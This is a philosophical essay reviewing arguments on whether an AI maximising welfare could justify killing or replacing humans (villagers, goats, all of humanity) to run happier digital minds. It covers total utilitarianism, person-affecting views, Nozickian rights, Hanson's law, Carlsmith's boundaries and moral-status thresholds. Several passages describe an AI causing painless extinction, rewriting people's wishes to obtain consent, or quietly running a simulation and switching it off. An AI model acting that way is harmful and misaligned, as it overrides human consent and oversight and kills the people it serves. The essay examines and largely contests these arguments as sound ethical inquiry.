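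Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity of natural minds, including consciousness. He also assumes that designers can fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and decline with age. His main premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who those people will be.

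Shiller defends the premise by starting from a weaker one that most people accept, that we should not enrich ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. Someone could accept this and still deny that we have to benefit those generations. Shiller replies that almost anything we do will change who lives in the distant future, so we can hardly raise or lower any particular person's welfare there. We can only bring about a better-off or worse-off population, and he sees no good reason to avoid the worse without also favouring the better. He adds that most large policies will do some harm in the far future. If we had to count those harms but could not weigh benefits against them, we might have to reject nearly every such policy.

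Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and the land, energy and materials that support them could support better ones. Parents who could have either a child with a good life or one with a much better life would have a reason to choose the second, and Shiller thinks this is true even if the better-off child is made of silicon.

Shiller considers the objection that some imperfection makes life richer. He grants that it may, but thinks evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount, and designers could include whichever hardships turned out to help. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than building new minds from scratch, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. He accepts that humans may also add to the world's diversity, but artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and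 a few small human communities might be enough to preserve whatever is valuable about our species.

An AI that followed Shiller could explain all this to the villagers, but if they went on having children, it would have to let them stay in the valley. His premise applies only when people now alive would lose comparatively little, and the villager in the opening example would lose everything. It is not obvious that people would lose little by having no children. Shiller attributes much of our reluctance to bias in favour of our own species, but a woman may want a baby for reasons that have nothing to do with her species.

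A total utilitarian would also lose little by waiting. If the plant could run for a million years, delaying it by a century would give up about one ten-thousandth of its value. That might still be far more welfare than the villagers will ever have, so the total view could require killing them anyway. But a small concern about mistakes or bad precedents might be enough to justify waiting.

The goats have much less protection. Shiller says in a footnote that he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the immense suffering of wild animals and free more resources for artificial creatures. His assurance about force concerns people's wishes, but goats cannot agree to stop breeding, so someone else would have to stop them.

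### "Making people happy, not making happy people"

Shiller says a sceptic could resist by denying that we owe much to future generations. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a view of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom quote his slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the new mind's 500 units don't count, so the AI has no reason to kill the villager. It also has no reason to produce Shiller's successors, unless they would benefit somebody now alive.

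Taken strictly, the slogan gives us no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating a child whose whole life would be miserable. Shulman and Bostrom cite Johann Frick for an asymmetric version, on which we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but none to create good ones. Similarly, we should not make promises we are going to break, but we have no duty to make more promises so that we can keep them.

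Some asymmetric views also require us to ensure that the future contains at least as much happiness as suffering. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on such a view it might be very important to create happy super-beneficiaries, to offset bad lives that will exist anyway. An AI that expected terrible suffering elsewhere in the galaxy could then have a reason to build its plant after all.

Climate change is a more familiar problem for the person-affecting view. Singer compares burning cheap fuel, which he calls Business As Usual, with a costly switch to sustainable energy. Burning the fuel makes life much worse for several centuries, though still worth living. But the two policies lead people to different jobs and places, where they meet different partners and have different children. By the twenty-third century, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. On a strict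 person-affecting view, the people born under Business As Usual have no complaint, because they would never have been born if we had cut our emissions. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such a view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and possibly a reason not to, if doing so would make people now alive worse off. Frick's asymmetry doesn't remove this problem, because the future people in Singer's example have lives worth living.

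Singer takes this as support for something closer to the total view. He also uses two cases from Parfit. In one, a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. In the other, a woman refuses to delay conception for three months, although any child she conceives now will have the same defect. Both children will have lives worth living, but much less good than a life without the defect. The two women seem to have acted equally wrongly, even though the second woman's child would not have existed if she had waited.

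McMahan thinks Parfit's cases of the two women do not support killing and replacing anyone. In those cases, the same number of people exist whichever option each woman chooses. If the AI kills a villager and makes a new mind, it creates somebody when it could have created nobody, and Parfit never inferred from such cases that we have a reason to do that. One can consistently hold that our successors, if we have any, should be as well off as possible and that we have no duty to produce extra ones. McMahan believes we do have some reason to create happy people, but he does not derive it from these cases. They seem to support Shiller's argument more, since he is mostly asking what kind of children the next generation should be.

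A person-affecting view also protects the villagers only for a limited time. Shulman and Bostrom note that it presumably contains no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the humans who would suffer belong to a later generation, whose identities depend on our choice. Suppose the AI builds a plant on the plateau that will not need the river for a hundred and fifty years. Its construction changes who moves away, who marries and who is born. When the water runs out, the valley will be inhabited by people who would not have existed if the plant had not been built.

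Once the digital minds exist, the view gives no reason to favor humans, and the minds' gains must again be weighed against the humans' losses. The minds could come to exist without any decision by the AI, if another company had already built the plant.

### Would it be so bad if a superintelligence killed everyone?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) sorts the possible answers by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The paper is about a superintelligence with the wrong values, but the classification is also useful for a benevolent one. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will, but they disagree about whether anything else matters.

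On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that an empty world would lack, such as future happiness, art, science or moral agents. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the empty world would be better than our continued existence, for instance because it would contain no human suffering.

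| View | Everyone dies violently | Everyone freely stops having children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, often mainly because of the future that is lost | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The deaths are very bad for most who hold this view, but the state that follows is better | Good, or at least better than carrying on |

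Narveson holds an equivalence view, and he concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. By contrast, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. Torres finds exceptions, including a radical environmental group that called for designer pathogens.

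People who hold equivalence views disagree about painless killing. Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everybody instantly, without warning. Someone who agrees with Epicurus might see nothing bad in this, while someone who thinks death harms its victims will still call it very bad. Torres also argues that people who knew the end was coming would feel a special despair, because they couldn't take comfort in the thought that life would go on. An AI that gave no warning would avoid causing this despair as well as pain.

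Whether replacement counts as human extinction depends on what "humanity" means, and people define it differently. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the superintelligence itself. On that definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Torres says we might still call this a horrible catastrophe, closer to genocide than to the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction but disagree about whether digital minds may take our place.

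Torres cites an estimate that the universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. Compared with a population that size, the deaths of eight billion humans would hardly affect total happiness. Total utilitarians therefore have a very strong reason to stop a paperclip maker that would leave the universe without any happy minds, and an equally strong reason to welcome an AI that would fill the universe with happy minds, even if it killed every human.

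### A painless extinction to power happier minds

If humans decide by 2100 never to leave Earth and never to let humans or AIs use more energy than they do then, nearly all the energy in the galaxy will go to waste. That energy could power an immense number of happy digital minds, so a total utilitarian could conclude that it would be good for an advanced AI to cause human extinction, preferably without pain, and put the energy to that use.

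Somebody can hold this view and still strongly oppose violence in ordinary life, where killing rarely leads to anything good. They would want the AI to choose the route that caused the least suffering. It might persuade people that their extinction was for the best, or alter their wishes so that they welcomed it. It might also move everyone into a simulation without their noticing, and later switch the simulation off.

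An opponent can reply that a wrong is still a wrong even if the victim doesn't notice it. People now alive very strongly prefer not to die, and an AI that rewrites that preference before killing them has not obtained their consent. On this view, the future matters because existing people want there to be one. They would be free to let humanity die out if everyone sincerely chose that, and they are also free to stay on one planet and leave the stars alone.

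The opponent might also deny that larger numbers make a world better. If a world of ten billion people is no better than a world of ten million who are equally happy, the AI has no reason to expand. But the same reasoning implies that torturing 10^100 people is no worse than torturing one. If we had to press one of two buttons that each created people who suffered for a century, it would surely matter which button created fewer. The objection from consent avoids this result and seems much safer to rely on.

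Suppose that fifty thousand hunter-gatherers live on land that could support five million farmers and townspeople with longer and easier lives. If an AI may replace humans with more numerous and happier minds, it is hard to see why it would have been wrong for settlers to kill the hunter-gatherers to make room. A total utilitarian will answer that real conquests were brutal, and that there were nearly always better ways to improve people's lives. An opponent of replacement can then imagine a weapon that kills all fifty thousand instantly. The total utilitarian can still object that neighbouring peoples would hear of it and fear being next, and that the settlers might learn to kill whenever it suited them. But an AI that killed every human at once would leave no neighbours to be afraid.

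## Rights to life and property as limits on maximising value

Many people would say that the settlers wronged the hunter-gatherers even if no neighbour ever heard of it. To defend that view, they need a reason against killing that doesn't depend on its consequences. Nozick offered one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which also contains his utility monster, by treating rights as side constraints.

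### Constraints and goals

An agent can have both constraints and a goal. As Nozick describes it, the agent rules out every act that would break a constraint, then picks the remaining act that best serves its goal. A Friendly AI built this way could aim at the greatest total welfare and still leave the villagers alone, because it would choose only among plans that kill nobody.

He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which tries to minimise the number of violations and so can require an agent to commit some itself. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is burning and killing its way through part of a town. If punishing one innocent person would calm the mob, an agent that minimised violations would punish that person. Similarly, suppose that two companies are fighting over the valley and will kill thousands of people before they stop. An AI that minimised killings might kill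 the villagers to end the fighting, but a constraint against killing would rule this out, even if the AI had no other way to stop it.

It can seem paradoxical to object strongly to killing yet refuse to kill one person to prevent three murders. Mack (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, replies that the paradox relies on two ideas that Nozick rejects, namely that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that bad results can be added up across different people.

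### Why nobody enjoys the total

Nozick argues that people's willingness to accept pain for their own greater benefit, as when they go to the dentist, doesn't justify harming some people so that others can gain more. The dentist's patient gets healthy teeth, while a villager who dies for the plant gets nothing. No larger being both suffers her death and enjoys the minds' happiness. Using her for their benefit, Nozick says, fails to respect the fact that she is a separate person with only one life.

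Like Parfit, a contributor to the essay collection *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that nobody needs the "silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains across people. Mack agrees that Nozick dismisses the utilitarian view too easily here. A utilitarian can start from the principle that we should maximise benefits relative to burdens, and treat the trip to the dentist as a special case that affects only one person.

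These replies seem right up to a point. The separateness of persons doesn't show that three million happy minds are no better than one, but it may still show that the AI would be wrong to kill somebody to produce them.

Mack finds a gap in that step too. Nozick's statement that there is "no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" could be read as saying only that no sum of other people's gains obliges the villager to give up her life or justifies anyone in taking it. But Nozick also means the stronger claim that whoever takes her life wrongs her. Mack suggests linking the two claims with the idea that people reasonably pursue ends of their own, and that we respect them by not sacrificing them to ours. He finds this suggestive but not compelling. The argument therefore works better as an explanation of side constraints for people who already accept them than as a proof for people who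 don't.

### The houses, the river and the wood

The constraint protects the houses most clearly, no matter how painless the deaths would be or how happy the replacements. It also protects any digital mind with the same rights, so the AI could not delete such a mind to make room for a better design. Nozick's rights are negative, meaning they forbid certain treatment but do not entitle anyone to help. Digital minds short of power therefore have no claim on the villagers' river merely because they need it.

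The same feature weakens the villagers' claim to the river. Nozick says a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because those things may belong to someone else. If the village owns the river, diverting it is theft. If nobody owns it, the villagers need another argument, which Nozick takes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke.

Locke held that people can come to own an unowned thing by working on it, so long as they leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. In Nozick's version, a claim to an unowned thing fails if it leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The villagers already use the river, so the AI may not claim all of it.

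The proviso also limits what existing owners may do. The owner of the only water hole left in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if they did nothing to dry up the others. So the AI may not cut off the village's water, even if it bought the land upstream long ago. But it may take the river if it compensates the villagers fully, for example by piping in equally good water.

Nozick thinks that ownership depends on how people came to hold something, not on its best use. Mack illustrates this with three people whose incomes could be 12, 10 and 9, or 4, 22 and 13. The second arrangement has the higher total, but the first person might have only 4 because the second person has enslaved them. An AI that looked only at the totals would miss this, and it would also miss whether it had bought the wood or stolen it.

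The book is less firm about whether the AI may take the wood and pay for it afterwards. Mack explains the difficulty using two legal terms. Under a property rule, nobody may take the wood without its owners' consent, whatever they pay, while under a liability rule they may take it if they fully compensate the owners. In a chapter on risk, Nozick seems to treat rights as protected by a liability rule. If the wood is worth 100 units to the villagers and 10,000 to the plant, the AI could then take it, pay 100 and keep a gain of 9,900. It could not take the villagers' lives on the same terms, because it cannot compensate the dead.

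A later chapter returns to the property rule, under which the villagers may refuse. Mack points out that this fits much better with Nozick's claim that nobody may use people without their consent. Nozick says that a system that allows violations in return for compensation uses people as means.

### An AI that claims every star but ours

No version of the theory gives the empty plateau much protection, and this weakness matters far more in space. Suppose the AI sends a probe to every star except the Sun and announces that it owns them all.

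Nozick doubts that labour could establish such a large claim. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the whole planet, the whole uninhabited universe or just the patch. It is also unclear why mixing your labour with something should make it yours. If you pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, you presumably lose the juice rather than gain the sea. So the AI probably gains very little by sending a probe. But suppose it then builds power stations around each star, so that it has clearly done work there.

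Locke's proviso also requires the AI to leave enough and as good for others. On Nozick's weaker reading, the AI must not make people worse off by stopping them from using what they used before. People now look at other stars, study them and steer by them. They would lose something real if the night sky went dark, but the AI could avoid most of that loss by leaving uncovered the few thousand stars that people can see without a telescope.

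On a stricter reading, the AI must not take away anyone's chance to claim a star unless something makes up for the loss. That would protect humans much better, but it could forbid anyone from owning any star. Whoever takes the last available star deprives everyone who comes later, so that claim is not allowed. The claim before it is then not allowed either, because it leaves the next person no star they may claim. The same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, including the first. Nozick sets out this regress and avoids it by requiring only the weaker proviso.

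Nozick's discussion of discoveries is more helpful to humans. Suppose somebody finds a medicine in a remote place and takes the entire supply. At first this makes nobody worse off, since the others would not have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that they would have, so Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might have to shrink. Similarly, if humans on their own would have settled a thousand stars over the next million years, the AI would eventually owe them a thousand stars or something equally good. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so the AI could keep all but one in a hundred million. It might owe less if it had already made people better off in other ways, such as by curing diseases.

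The proviso would matter much more in about a billion years, when the Sun will probably make the Earth too hot to live on. The AI would then be like the owner of the last water hole. Nozick also says the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway to leave. By the same reasoning, the AI would have to let human refugees settle around another star and could not charge them whatever it liked.

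For the intervening billion years, the proviso ensures only that humans are no worse off than they would have been without the AI's claim. This standard is easy to meet, because humans might never have reached most of the stars anyway. Nozick notes that people who believe in collective property also have to explain how the group came to own it, so anyone who says humanity owns the stars in common would need such an explanation. Carlsmith likewise says in the 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense.

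### When enough is at stake

On a threshold view, a right may not be violated for ordinary gains but may be violated if respecting it would be disastrous. Even the right not to be killed might have such a threshold. Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

Suppose an AI may kill an innocent person only if this secures at least a million other lives. To clear the village of three hundred people, it would need to secure three hundred million lives. A plant that runs three million minds at a time falls short by a factor of a hundred. But if the plant operates for a million years and each mind lives for a century, it supports thirty billion lives in total, a hundred times the threshold.

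Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. If each killing had to secure a trillion lives, the AI would need to secure about 10^22 lives to justify killing all eight billion humans. The universe could support an estimated 10^58 digital people, about 10^36 times that number. If the AI only had to consider expected numbers, even a tiny chance of securing that future would be enough. Carlsmith, who credits a discussion with the philosopher Will MacAskill, notes that threshold views therefore face much the same problem as utilitarianism.

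A defender can point out that the relevant number is the gain from the killing itself. If the AI can fill the galaxies and leave the valley alone, it cannot justify killing the villagers by citing 10^58 lives that will exist anyway. Numbers that large become relevant when humans block the whole project, for instance by forbidding any AI ever to leave the Earth.

The defender could also count only harm to those who already exist, since an empty galaxy is hardly a moral horror in the way a plague is. But like the person-affecting view, this version doesn't protect the weaker beings once trillions of digital minds exist and will die without more power. The AI might have created those minds itself, so the view also needs a rule that agents cannot justify killing by citing an emergency they deliberately caused.

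Nozick gives a reason to be uneasy with any finite threshold. If somebody lends you a tool on the condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough, the tool isn't completely yours, but it is still a tool. Likewise, a villager whom the AI may kill for the sake of a million lives would still be a resource, though one with a very strict condition on its use. Almost no human could ever achieve a gain that large, but an AI with a galaxy at its disposal might.

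An absolutist avoids these calculations by saying that the AI may never kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. The drawback is clearest when existing people need rescuing. If an absolutist AI could stop a plague from killing everyone on Earth only by killing one villager, it would let eight billion people die, probably including the villager.

The absolutist can reply that the constraint concerns only what the AI does, and that the plague, not the AI, kills them. Many people will find that hard to accept. They will much more easily accept that the AI should let a galaxy stay empty, since nobody suffers from not being created. A constraint therefore seems easier to defend than a simple threshold or a strict absolute if it might allow exceptions to save a vast number of existing beings, but never for the benefits of creating new ones.

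### What the villagers' consent would be worth

Nozick's constraint allows the AI to buy the whole valley if the villagers agree to sell. According to Nozick, they do not have to like the plant, as long as they gain enough from the sale to agree to it. But if they would have refused had they known what the AI intended, it is using them merely as a means, even if it pays them well. Nozick asks whether the buyer has to reveal its plans, but leaves the question to moral philosophy because he is writing about politics.

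Suppose the AI explains everything and offers each household an excellent house in the city. Its power to persuade is still a problem. If it could just as easily have persuaded a villager to stay, her agreement is very weak evidence of what she wants or what would be good for her. She might ask her sister for advice, but the AI may have persuaded her sister too. An independent adviser about as capable as the AI would help, if the villagers could tell that it was independent.

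The AI could also make refusing to sell less attractive. Since the villagers have no right to its help, it could buy the only shop and close it, then buy the neighbouring farms and let the road decay. Each step might be legal, and each household might eventually sell willingly, but the AI would have deliberately made staying worse.

The Lockean proviso rules out some of this. Nozick imagines a buyer who secretly bids to every owner of a vital substance at once. Each owner sells, assuming that they can buy more from the others, and the buyer ends up with all of it. The sales together violate the proviso, although no single sale does. The AI therefore could not buy every well in the valley this way and let the villagers go thirsty. The proviso might not stop it from closing the shop, because the villagers may still be no worse off than if nobody had ever opened one.

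People's consent to move to the city would mean more if they could refuse and keep the life they had, or try the city for a year and then return. But insisting on ideal conditions could also stop people from accepting an offer they would be delighted with. An agreement to die deserves far more suspicion than an agreement to move, because nobody can try death and then return.

### Hanson's case for trusting law

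Rights protect the villagers only if the AI respects those rights. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about powerful robots' values and more about whether the robots share a law with us. He thinks both his students and two dozen experts at a workshop missed the main point. The students mostly wanted future robots to be weak and stupid, while the experts would accept very capable robots but thought it extremely important that they have the right values.

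He compares the problem to choosing a country to move to. You would look for a place where you could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, and you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be like retirees abroad, with little work to sell. They could still live comfortably on what they owned if the robots applied the same law to humans as to each other.

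*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why powerful agents might keep such a law even if they were not kind. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the side of whoever is being dominated. An agent that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit most of that group without anybody reporting it. The others would have reason to refuse, because once a majority has robbed one minority, any of them might belong to the next. The post recommends avoiding an obvious division between humans and machines, since everyone might expect everyone else to stop obeying the law at that line.

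In the same post, Hanson admits that an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined need not worry about the law. Writers usually picture a Friendly AI as roughly that powerful, so his proposal may fail in the case at issue. Hanson could say that we should keep any single agent from becoming so powerful. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help the villagers if such an agent already exists.

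The fear of being robbed next deters agents who want to keep what they have. An AI that cares only about total welfare has less to fear from the precedent, because it would willingly give up its resources to a better user. If most of the powerful agents shared that goal, they might agree about the valley without conspiring. Law could therefore protect the villagers better against many selfish machines than against many impartial ones.

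Goats would get even less from it. Hanson remarks that wild animals do not obey laws, that it is hard to form productive relationships with them, and that people pay them lip service but do not really like them much.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues against Hanson that, in principle, a world economy devoted to pleasing you would be far better than one that merely traded with you. This is true, but it assumes that designers can give the AI those values, so Hanson's law is more attractive to people who doubt that they can.

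### Carlsmith's case for respecting boundaries

Carlsmith wants powerful agents to respect others' boundaries even when nobody could force them to. He thinks being "nice" to agents with different values includes giving some weight to what they want, simply because they want it. For example, if aliens don't want to die, that in itself is a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think others' wishes should decide everything, because some agents are sadists.

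Carlsmith also describes "meddling preferences", which concern what people do within a space that is properly theirs. His example comes from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by aliens who practise something like factory farming. Carlsmith points out that the aliens' cruelty is a large part of the case for taking over their world. He thinks that if they were peaceful, felt little pleasure or pain, and spent everything on paperclips, Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Likewise, an AI that thinks the villagers make poor use of their valley should not take it for that reason, but it could still intervene if one of them were torturing a child or a digital mind.

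Carlsmith would extend this respect to AIs. If AIs with moral status already lived alongside us when somebody carried out CEV, he thinks it plausible that their wishes should count too. Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that humans should keep their options open. Dai argued that if humans later discover the correct moral theory, they may regret having given much of the universe to agents who reject it, whereas they can always share power after they finish reflecting. Carlsmith replied that the programmers carrying out CEV could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity. Dai answered that programmers who refused to share power would provoke conflict, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone.

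Boundaries are also hard to define. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, points out that parents may send a child to school against the child's wishes but may not abuse the child. We usually explain the difference by harm rather than boundaries. Tailcalled adds that somebody could make huge numbers of the simplest beings whose boundaries count. If the AI had to respect them all, whoever first filled the plateau with tiny minds could keep everyone else out. A theory of boundaries therefore needs some limit on creating such beings, such as Yudkowsky's rule that their creators must provide for them.

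Nice agents might also lose to ruthless ones. In a comment on the same essay, Steven Byrnes notes that a ruthless agent can follow the rules when a good reputation is useful and break them when nobody can stop it. Carlsmith raises a similar worry in a talk, asking whether good values can survive competition with "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake.

Carlsmith does not think respecting boundaries is enough for a good future. In a note, he imagines a world where everyone obeys the law and some minimal ethical rules, yet all the sentient agents eventually die, lose their property or fall behind their competitors. The villagers could lose the valley in a similar way, by selling it one field at a time to a buyer that never breaks a rule.

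## Whether more capable beings have a higher moral status

Many people would let an AI kill a goat to put the valley to better use, but would forbid it to kill a villager. They think the goat matters in its own right, but less than a villager does. A digital mind in the plant might surpass the villagers in intelligence by more than the villagers surpass the goats. If moral status rises with capacities such as intelligence, the villagers' rights may stop an AI from sacrificing them for other humans, but not from sacrificing them for minds of higher status.

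### Gaining more and counting for more

An AI could have two quite different reasons to send the river's power to the plant. The minds there might gain more welfare from it than the villagers would, which makes them super-beneficiaries. Or a gain of the same size might count for more when a digital mind has it, which makes the mind a super-patient. Suppose the AI has one spare unit of power to give away:

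| Who gets the power | Welfare gained | Weight of each unit | Weighted gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A villager | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A super-beneficiary | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A super-patient | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The two digital minds tie here, but not in every case. Suppose the villager and both minds are in equally intense pain for an hour, and the AI can help only one of them. It has no reason to prefer the super-beneficiary to the villager, but it counts the super-patient's hour of pain as five hours. If everyone would lose forty equally good years by dying, saving 61 super-patients would outweigh saving all three hundred villagers, because 61 × 5 = 305. A mind with both advantages would get a weighted gain of 50 from the unit of power.

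Once we have settled what welfare is, the 10 in the table is a matter of fact about how a mind works and what it feels. The 5 doesn't measure anything in the mind, so it requires a moral argument.

Ordinary judgements about animals don't prove that there are such weights. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that someone who would save a human before a bird may simply think the human has more at stake in staying alive. The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends a theory built on this idea, the Interests Model, which gives all sentient beings the same status but allows that we owe more to those with more or stronger interests (Douglas 2012, *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*). On this model there are no super-patients. The villagers gain little from that, because the super-beneficiary still outweighs them by 10 to 2 and the goats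 now have the same status as the villagers.

### Why status might come in degrees

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that animals count morally but have a lower status than people. On his view, the same amount of pain matters less in a mouse than in a person.

One of Kagan's main arguments concerns distribution. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less of what makes a life good than almost any human's, so if mice had our status, we would apparently have to put enormous effort into helping them before we helped most people. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that a mouse's claims count for less. A review essay, *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), denies that equal status would be too demanding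 and rejects his view that moral standing ultimately rests on agency.

Kagan's argument is about mice, but digital minds could use it against us. A villager is very badly off compared with a mind that enjoys ten thousand blissful years, so priority for the worse off would favour the villager. The mind could reply that putting humans first is as absurd as putting mice first. Shulman and Bostrom report that Kagan thinks a status above ours is possible, because the capacities that give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree.

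Humans also differ in these capacities, yet hardly anybody thinks that cleverer people have a higher status. *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* (Elmore, 2022) discusses Kagan's answer, which is that moral rules have to suit the limited creatures who use them. He argues that because we could not rank everyone precisely, we should recognise only a few broad levels and put all people on the same one. This is sensible for humans, but a superintelligence might be able to rank everyone precisely. Kagan would then need another reason for it to treat all the villagers as equals, such as the resentment that ranking them would cause.

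Nozick asked in 1974 whether beings above persons could treat us as we treat animals. He was discussing the view that we may harm animals whenever this produces a greater total benefit, as utilitarianism allows, but may not do the same to people. Suppose beings from another galaxy were as far above us as we suppose we are above animals. Nozick suggested that perhaps no one may sacrifice a human for other humans, but a higher being may sacrifice one for higher beings. Our present ban on using people fits this idea and an unconditional ban equally well, because nobody has yet met such a being.

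### What follows if status has no ceiling

If moral status kept rising with capacity, a single mind could count ten billion times as much as a human. It would then outweigh all eight billion humans together whenever it and each human had the same amount to lose. This resembles the utility monster, except that the mind would not have to enjoy anything more than we do.

Side constraints might not stop a Friendly AI from overriding weaker beings, because status may also determine how strong a being's rights are. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He supposes for the sake of argument that we may kill one innocent person if this is the only way to stop others from wrongfully killing about a thousand. We might then be allowed to kill one ordinary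 person to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, but we might have to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

Differences of this size would hardly matter to the village. If the numbers scale proportionally, killing three hundred villagers would be permissible only to save 300,000 people or 270,000 supra-persons. McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for welfare, so some of the difference may come from how much they would lose by dying rather than from their status.

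Without a ceiling, though, the number keeps falling as the minds become more capable. At some point, saving one mind would justify killing one villager, and later all three hundred. Eventually, a benefit to the mind might justify killing them even if its life were not in danger.

### Buchanan's case for a ceiling

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that personhood is a threshold. A being is a person if it has a capacity such as reasoning about what to do, or holding others accountable and answering to them, however well it uses that capacity. Some people reason much better than others, but this doesn't give them a stronger right to life. Buchanan assumes that all persons have the same moral status. He thinks that greatly improving someone's reasoning would presumably produce an enhanced person rather than a being of a higher kind.

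Buchanan also finds it hard to imagine what a higher status would be. Persons are already inviolable, meaning roughly that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others, and it is unclear what further protection a superior being could have. Nobody has described the capacity that would give a being this higher status either. He accepts that this does not prove a higher status impossible, but he finds the claim unconvincing until someone explains it better.

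If Buchanan is right, an AI can't justify clearing the village by pointing out how brilliant the minds in the plant are. In the table, the super-patient's weight would fall from 5 to 1, but the super-beneficiary would still gain 10.

McMahan rejects the idea that persons are strictly inviolable, since most people would make exceptions like the one in his example. If persons are violable to a very low degree, a superior being could be violable to an even lower one. This would answer Buchanan's question about what further protection a higher moral status could give.

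### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

Anyone who explains a goat's lower moral status by its lesser capacities must also explain why capacities beyond the human level would not raise status further. McMahan considers the view that there is only one threshold of moral status, with every animal below it and humans above it alongside beings vastly superior to us. He calls this view "too congenial to be true" and suspects that it reflects self-interest, conceit or favouritism towards our own kind.

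A defender of the threshold can reply that it marks a difference in kind. A goat cannot justify its actions to anyone, while a villager and a superintelligence both can, though the superintelligence does it better. It is much less arbitrary to draw a line at having an ability than at having a certain amount of it. McMahan largely accepts this, since he suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing the capacities we already have would not raise our moral status.

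But our own special capacities seem to have emerged as evolution improved simpler ones in our animal ancestors, and McMahan thinks further improvement could produce new capacities again. One example he suggests is an ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which might be a better basis for moral agency than empathy. Another is a strong form of free will, which many philosophers doubt we have. Many people say free will raises us above animals. If a digital mind has the strong form and we lack it, they would have to admit that the mind outranks us by their own standard. McMahan concedes that such speculations prove nothing.

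The line between us and less capable beings may also be less sharp than the reply assumes. A well-trained dog or a small child can answer for a few of the things it does. DeGrazia argues that superior beings would be as justified in thinking they outrank us as we are in thinking we outrank animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, notes that this argument presupposes that Buchanan's assumption of equality is false. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that anyone who ranks persons above animals out of respect for their capacities is committed to ranking radically enhanced persons higher still.

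Some humans have cognitive capacities no greater than those of the most psychologically developed animals, yet most people firmly believe that these humans have the same moral status as everyone else. This belief gives them a reason to deny that status depends only on capacities, and so to doubt that a more capable mind has a higher status than an ordinary human. But they then need another explanation for why animals have a lower status, and McMahan thinks nobody has yet given a satisfactory one.

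Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that even if Buchanan's threshold exists, there could be another above it. He calls a threshold strong if no improvement beyond it raises status, and weak if moderate improvements don't raise status but much larger ones can. He compares weak thresholds to the classes in a Spanish school. Everyone in the intermediate class gets the same lessons, although some know more than others, but there is still an advanced class. The equality of all human persons is consistent with either kind of threshold, because human abilities might differ only moderately.

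Agar then infers that a higher level of moral status probably exists, because we already know of three levels (none for rocks, some for sentient animals, and more for persons) and mental powers could grow far beyond ours. This seems weak evidence. Since rocks have no status, the examples include only one step between levels that have any, the step from sentient animals to persons. Someone who thinks persons have higher status because they are accountable has no reason to expect another step.

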